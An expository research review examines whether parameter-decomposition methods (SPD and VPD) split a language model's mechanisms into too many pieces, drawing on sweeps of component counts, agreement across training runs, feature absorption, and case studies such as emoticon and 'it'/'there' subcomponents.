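*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applies SPD to a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. The task requires an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came next. Each sequence has 64 tokens, including a special token that appears once at a random position and again at the end. The network has to predict the token that followed the special token's first appearance. The first layer records, at that token's position, that the special token came just before it. In the second layer, the final position attends to that position and copies the token's identity.

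Christensen and Smith allowed 100 subcomponents for each of the six matrices they examined, and SPD used 16 in total. Five matrices needed only one each, at the expected positions. The sixth, which carries the copied token's identity, had 11, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith think it needs more than one because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

This is encouraging on splitting, since SPD could have used many more pieces for that matrix, perhaps nearly one per token. But nobody knows whether 11 is the right number. The matrix could contain one mechanism for copying any token, or several for different groups of tokens. Christensen and Smith note that the true mechanisms are hard to establish even in such a small transformer.

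Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) also decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and the other about Tiger Woods playing golf. It used 96 subcomponents across the whole model, and three of them, in the first MLP, were specific to the athletes' names. Removing those three subcomponents' directions from the original weights made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport and left unrelated facts largely unaffected.

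With so little data, however, SPD tended to create mechanisms that were not in the original model. It could build a small new circuit out of weights that the model did not use for the two sentences, often in the last layer, and mark almost everything else as unimportant. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith added losses computed with only a random selection of layers replaced and the rest left intact. They expect the problem to shrink with more data, because such a circuit would cause errors on other texts. The protection from random masks therefore also depends on varied data.

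Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in the VPD paper that nobody applying SPD had measured how well the decompositions withstand adversarial masks, so some of them could contain flaws that random masks rarely expose.

### None of the networks could test absorption

Chanin and colleagues found that absorption arises when one feature (the child) implies another (the parent), but the features in the identity and compressed-computation networks occur independently. Absorption would raise the minimality loss in these networks. For two features of equal strength, each present on 5% of inputs, the average number of pieces needed would rise from 0.10 to 0.145, because the child would usually appear without the parent. SPD's success in finding clean, separate pieces here is therefore no evidence of what it would do with a real hierarchy.

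The other networks don't fill this gap. Braun and colleagues also built a network by hand that computes four functions of the same number, each switched on by its own control signal. The number is present with every signal, as a parent feature is present with each of its children, but the network produces no output for the number alone, so there is no general mechanism to absorb. The induction task has no designed hierarchy either. In the GPT-2 experiment, "athlete" could be a parent of both names, but two sentences are too few to show whether a general piece fails to activate where it should.

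*Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test of dictionaries on a toy model designed to produce absorption. In that model, nested dictionaries avoid absorption entirely.

Researchers could adapt the pentagon network for a similar test of SPD or VPD, using the frequencies from Chanin and colleagues' artificial data. A parent feature would be active on 25% of inputs and a child feature on 5%, always together with the parent. The plain split would then need 0.30 pieces per input on average and the absorbed split 0.25, so training would favor absorption. Researchers would also have to fix the features' strengths or make them vary together, because independent variation would remove most of this advantage.

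## Whether the number of components stops growing in a language model

Nobody knows how many mechanisms a language model contains, so researchers can't check a decomposition against a known answer as they can in a toy network. They can instead test whether the number of units in the decomposition depends on how many the analyst supplies. Bushnaq and colleagues ran this test on their four-layer language model, and the result is the main evidence for their claim that VPD avoids splitting in practice.

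### Varying the supply of subcomponents

They trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the 38,912 subcomponents of their main run. They then counted the subcomponents that were active at least once per million tokens:

| Size relative to the main run | Subcomponents supplied | In use | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19,456 | 6,500–7,000 | 33–36% |
| 1 | 38,912 | 6,500–7,000 | 17–18% |
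| 2 | 77,824 | 6,500–7,000 | 8–9% |
| 4 | 155,648 | 6,500–7,000 | 4–5% |

Even if all the variation between 6,500 and 7,000 were growth, an eightfold increase in the supply of components would have raised the number in use by less than 8%. The group also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model, with dictionaries of 4k and 32k latents. The transcoders used nearly all their latents at both sizes, so the number in use rose roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

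The group reports that sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same in all four VPD runs, so the extra subcomponents in the larger runs went unused. If the larger runs had been less sparse or less accurate, the flat count would be weaker evidence that the number of components stops growing.

The main run gives similar evidence within a single decomposition. Each of the four layers had 9,728 subcomponents available. The first layer used 3,709, the second 848, the third 1,943 and the fourth 3,472, counting a subcomponent as used if its average causal importance was above one in a million. In the second layer's attention, the query matrix used only 15 of its 512 subcomponents and the key matrix 48 of 512. If VPD tended to use however many subcomponents were available, the four layers should have used more similar numbers.

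Bushnaq and colleagues say they saw the same pattern in a smaller, two-layer language model trained on simple stories, but give no counts. Nobody outside the group appears to have repeated the sweep.

The sweep is better evidence that the number of components stays flat than it is for the group's explanation that the ablation requirement keeps it flat. Testing that explanation would mean repeating the sweep without random or adversarial masks to see whether the number then grows. It would also help to sweep transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is. Representing distinctions that don't affect the output would do less to lower these transcoders' loss, so the number of latents they use might grow more slowly too.

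### Two counts for one decomposition

The middle of the sweep includes the main run, for which the paper elsewhere reports 9,972 alive subcomponents. That higher count covers subcomponents whose average causal importance is above 0.000001, while the sweep's count covers those active at least once per million tokens.

These thresholds would be equivalent if every importance were either 0 or 1, but importances can be fractional. An average importance can never exceed the share of tokens on which the importance is above zero, so if any importance above zero had counted as activity in the sweep, its count should have been at least as high as the other one. Most likely, weak importances did not count as activity in the sweep. For example, a subcomponent with an importance of 0.01 on one token in a thousand has an average of 0.00001, ten times the second threshold, but it would still count as unused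 if activity required an importance above 0.1.

The threshold therefore determines whether about 3,000 to 3,500 subcomponents, roughly a third of the higher figure, count as alive. These subcomponents seem to matter little for the model's output. When the group ran the model with only the subcomponents whose importance was above 0 on each token, the average prediction error was 2.94, compared with 2.95 for a cutoff of 0.1.

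Bushnaq and colleagues warn against relying on counts of firings, because subcomponents often have very small, meaningless firings that make it hard to choose a cutoff. They prefer to look at each subcomponent's average importance on a logarithmic scale, where a sharp drop usually separates the used from the unused. The figure of 9,972 comes closer to this method, but they give it only for the main run. If the number of weakly important subcomponents grew with the number available, the published sweep might not show it. The group could check this without new training by applying the second threshold to the other three runs.

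### Other ways to get a flat count

The sweep shows that the number of subcomponents available doesn't determine how many VPD uses, but it doesn't show whether each one is a whole mechanism. Suppose the model had 1,000 mechanisms and the training loss favoured splitting each into seven pieces. VPD would then use about 7,000 subcomponents whenever at least that many were available, and the count would be just as flat. Such over-splitting is possible in principle because the frequency penalty can favour dividing a mechanism along directions that the network already separates. The number of these directions depends on the network and the data, not on how many subcomponents are available.

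The count could also be flat because VPD misses some mechanisms at every size. The original model has an average prediction error of 2.71. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the error is between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a similar result for another interpretability method, a dictionary of 16 million latents that recovered 10% by the same measure when it replaced one layer of GPT-4. But the subcomponents marked as important still leave out something that helps the model predict text, and adding more subcomponents did not recover it.

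Leask and colleagues found that wider dictionaries recover some missing information. There are at least two possible reasons why VPD did not. What remains may consist of many tiny effects that don't form mechanisms, in which case a flat count is correct. Or the minimality loss may penalize weaker mechanisms too heavily for them to be marked as important, however many subcomponents are available. In that case, the weight of that loss would help determine the number of units, much as dictionary width does for an SAE. Running the sweep at several loss weights would help distinguish these explanations.

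### Matching units between sizes

The group also compared the directions of the units, mainly to find out whether the transcoders' extra latents were splits or new features. They matched each unit in one decomposition with any units in another that wrote in a similar direction, defined as a cosine similarity above 0.5. A unit with several matches in a larger decomposition may have split. For VPD, they used only the subcomponents of the second MLP matrix, which writes to the residual stream as a transcoder's decoder does.

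In the 4k per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the 32k version. In the smallest VPD run, 2.7% of subcomponents had more than one match in the largest run. The group reports similar results for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7.

This is good evidence that many transcoder latents split. It doesn't show what share of the extra latents came from splitting, because the percentage describes the smaller dictionary, and some of the extra latents may represent new concepts.

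The test can also detect some splits that a count would miss, such as the earlier example of algebra and geometry pieces replacing a general maths piece. If the three outputs are perpendicular and equally large, each new piece's write direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general piece's, so the test would match both to it. But the test can detect this split only if the smaller decomposition contains the general piece. If both decompositions have already split it, neither the test nor a count would detect the split.

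The low figure for VPD is also hard to interpret. A subcomponent may lack a second match because it did not split, or because the larger run found entirely different directions.

### Agreement between training runs

The same paper shows that the second possibility is a real concern. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five decompositions with identical settings but different random seeds. For each unit in one run, they found the most similar unit in another, and then averaged these best similarities. They did the same for transcoders:

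| Units compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.35 |
| VPD write directions before training | 0.13 |

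VPD's write directions agree across runs far better than chance, but their average agreement of 0.48 is just below the 0.5 required for a match. Many subcomponents may therefore have no match even in another run of the same size, let alone two matches in a larger one. The matching test used transcoders trained on each layer's output, which agree much better across runs. The gap between 57.0% and 2.7% may therefore partly reflect a difference in how reproducible the two methods are.

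Poor agreement could hide a moderate amount of splitting in VPD, but it would have to be very poor to hide as much as the transcoders show. As a rough estimate, suppose each unit that splits becomes two pieces, and each piece independently has probability q of being similar enough to count as a match. The share of units with two matches is then q² times the share that split. If q is 0.9 for the transcoders, about 70% of their latents split. In VPD, 2.7% of subcomponents have two matches, so about 11% split if q is 0.5, and 30% if q is 0.3. For VPD to have split as much as the transcoders, q would have to be about 0.2.

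The subcomponents in the matching test may also be more reproducible than average. Vigouroux and Sharkey find that write directions vary most in the query and key matrices of attention. Attention depends on queries and keys only through their dot products, so both can rotate together without changing the result. Vigouroux and Sharkey call this system drift and suspect that it also affects the signals passed between the two MLP matrices. The matching test used directions that write to the residual stream, and these may drift less. The sweep's component count is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on matching directions.

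A useful control would be to run the matching test on transcoders trained on the model's final output, which agree between runs about as poorly as VPD does. If these transcoders also had few double matches while using nearly all their latents, the 2.7% would be weak evidence about splitting in VPD.

Comparing whole components instead of single subcomponents hardly improves the poor agreement between runs. The average similarity is 0.28 for rank-one matrices and 0.32 for groups of them. (The figure for rank-one matrices is lower than those in the table because the similarity of two such matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions.) Agreement should improve more than this if many mechanisms in the language model are like the identity matrix in the toy network, which always needs two subcomponents, though any two independent directions will work. Different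 runs could then agree on the number of subcomponents but not on their directions. The grouping algorithm may partly explain the small improvement, since the researchers did not tune it carefully.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these numbers matter. Training finds good networks partly because many different settings of the weights work well. They think there may similarly be "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all faithful to the model. They would like different runs to agree, but they care more about faithfulness.

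This is a reasonable position, but it weakens the original argument that components avoid splitting because they correspond to the network's mechanisms. If many different sets of components are equally good, the network doesn't determine which set an analyst gets. A stable count would then show that these sets are similar in size, but it wouldn't show that any of them contains the right units.

### Six subcomponents for emoticons

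Another way to look for splitting is to examine subcomponents that seem to have the same function. In the second MLP matrix of the third layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that activate on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They activate weakly or not at all on the same characters in other contexts.

In a dictionary, six latents for this would look like a typical case of feature splitting. Whether it is splitting here depends on when the subcomponents are important and what they write:

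| Important on | Write directions | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The same tokens | Different | One mechanism with a rank of up to six |
| Different emoticons | Similar | One mechanism split by its inputs |
| Different emoticons | Different | Several separate mechanisms |

The paper lists the six together without comparing them in this way, so the example doesn't settle the question. All three interpretations are compatible with a flat count.

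The group also edited one of the six subcomponents to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face, ":o". They replaced its write direction with one that strongly promotes the letter "o". This raised the probability of "o", but a conventional method that trains a small addition to the weights worked better and had fewer side effects when it had 947 examples to learn from. The group chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them, so they call the example cherry-picked.

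The edit doesn't show whether one subcomponent handles all emoticons, because the group measured success only on tokens where the edited subcomponent was important. If the other five handle different emoticons, the edit could have missed those without lowering its score. Similarly, editing one subcomponent to remove a dangerous ability from a model might leave others that serve the same ability.

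### Overlapping subcomponents for "it" and "there"

An example that is easier to assess comes from the second layer's attention, where one query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, such as "seems". It directs attention to earlier words through two key subcomponents. One responds to "it", and the other responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Both can therefore contribute to the attention from "is" to "it" in the phrase "it is".

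An attention score is an exact sum of contributions from pairs of query and key subcomponents, so Bushnaq and colleagues could look at each pair separately. The key for "it" contributes more to phrases such as "it is unusual", where "it" refers to nothing in particular. In a prompt containing "make it probable", only this key draws attention to "it". The same four value subcomponents most often accompany both keys and carry information forward from the same tokens, but a fifth mainly accompanies the key for "there". Bushnaq and colleagues describe the two keys' roles as overlapping but somewhat specialised.

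Both keys can be in use on "it", so this differs from the usual kind of splitting, in which the narrow unit replaces the broad one. But the keys may not be two separate mechanisms. The network may have a single two-dimensional mechanism for words that come before these verbs, which VPD has divided somewhat arbitrarily. Comparing the five runs with different seeds could help show which is true. If the other runs also found one key for "it" and another for all three words, the division would probably come from the network. If some instead had one key for "it" and another for only "there" and "here", the number of keys would be the same, but the boundary between them would depend partly on chance.

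Some of the untidiness probably comes from the network itself. The pair that detects "it is" sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The group suggests that the model may be too small, or the layer too early, for a cleaner detector. A faithful decomposition should reproduce such flaws, even if they make its units harder to tell apart.

### Targeted decomposition and larger models

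Vigouroux and Sharkey obtained better agreement between runs by decomposing only part of what the model does. Their method trains on target texts and ordinary text. On the target texts, a small set of subcomponents has to reproduce the model's output while an adversary weakens or removes the remainder of each matrix. On ordinary text, the remainder stays fully on. The minimality loss applies to the subcomponents on both kinds of text but never to the remainder, so mechanisms that the target texts don't use end up in the remainder.

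They ran this twice on the four-layer model with different seeds, using the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The read directions of the matched subcomponents were very similar in the two runs, and so were most write directions, except in the query and key matrices. This suggests that full decompositions agree less partly because they are hard to train. But two short prompts are also a much easier test. They produce few distinct activations, and the method can merge subcomponents that always occur together on them, so the runs have less room to differ.

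A related check gives some evidence against splitting by context. Of the 77 subcomponents that Vigouroux and Sharkey found for the two prompts together, 32 matched subcomponents in both the separate numpy and pandas decompositions, 18 matched only the numpy one, and 19 only the pandas one. If the method tended to create a separate copy of each mechanism for each context, fewer subcomponents should have matched both.

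The method also leaves many subcomponents unused. It used 77 of the 1,920 available for the two prompts, and 1,638 of the 6,584 available for CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey varied the number available only on the toy network for compressed computation. When they targeted three of its 100 functions, the method found exactly three mechanisms in the input matrix, and it worked even with only five subcomponents per matrix.

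One result resembles feature splitting. A subcomponent in the last layer is active on indentation in CSS code but not in Python code, much as a latent in an early dictionary fired on "the" only in mathematical prose. This subcomponent is too narrow if the network handles indentation the same way in both languages, but separate units are correct if the network uses it differently. Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that the subcomponent also carries information about being in a CSS file, but leave the question open.

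Vigouroux and Sharkey also applied the method to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, compared with 28 million in the four-layer model. For the same two prompts, it found 248 subcomponents, about three times as many as in the four-layer model, so the number grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. When they swapped the write directions of two subcomponents, one for each prompt, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", with little effect on other text. The subcomponents were not trained to allow such swaps, so the result is good evidence that they correspond to real connections in the network. However, Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only two pairs, and they describe short memorised phrases as a relatively easy case.

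None of this tests whether the total number of subcomponents stays flat in a larger model. Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small on only two sentences and did not vary the number of subcomponents supplied. Cao and colleagues say that on models larger than the four-layer one, VPD gives decompositions that are hard to interpret and work poorly for editing. They are proposing a rival method, and they criticize the quality of the subcomponents rather than their number. But if they are right, we could learn little from a flat count alone in a larger model, because the subcomponents being counted might not correspond to mechanisms.
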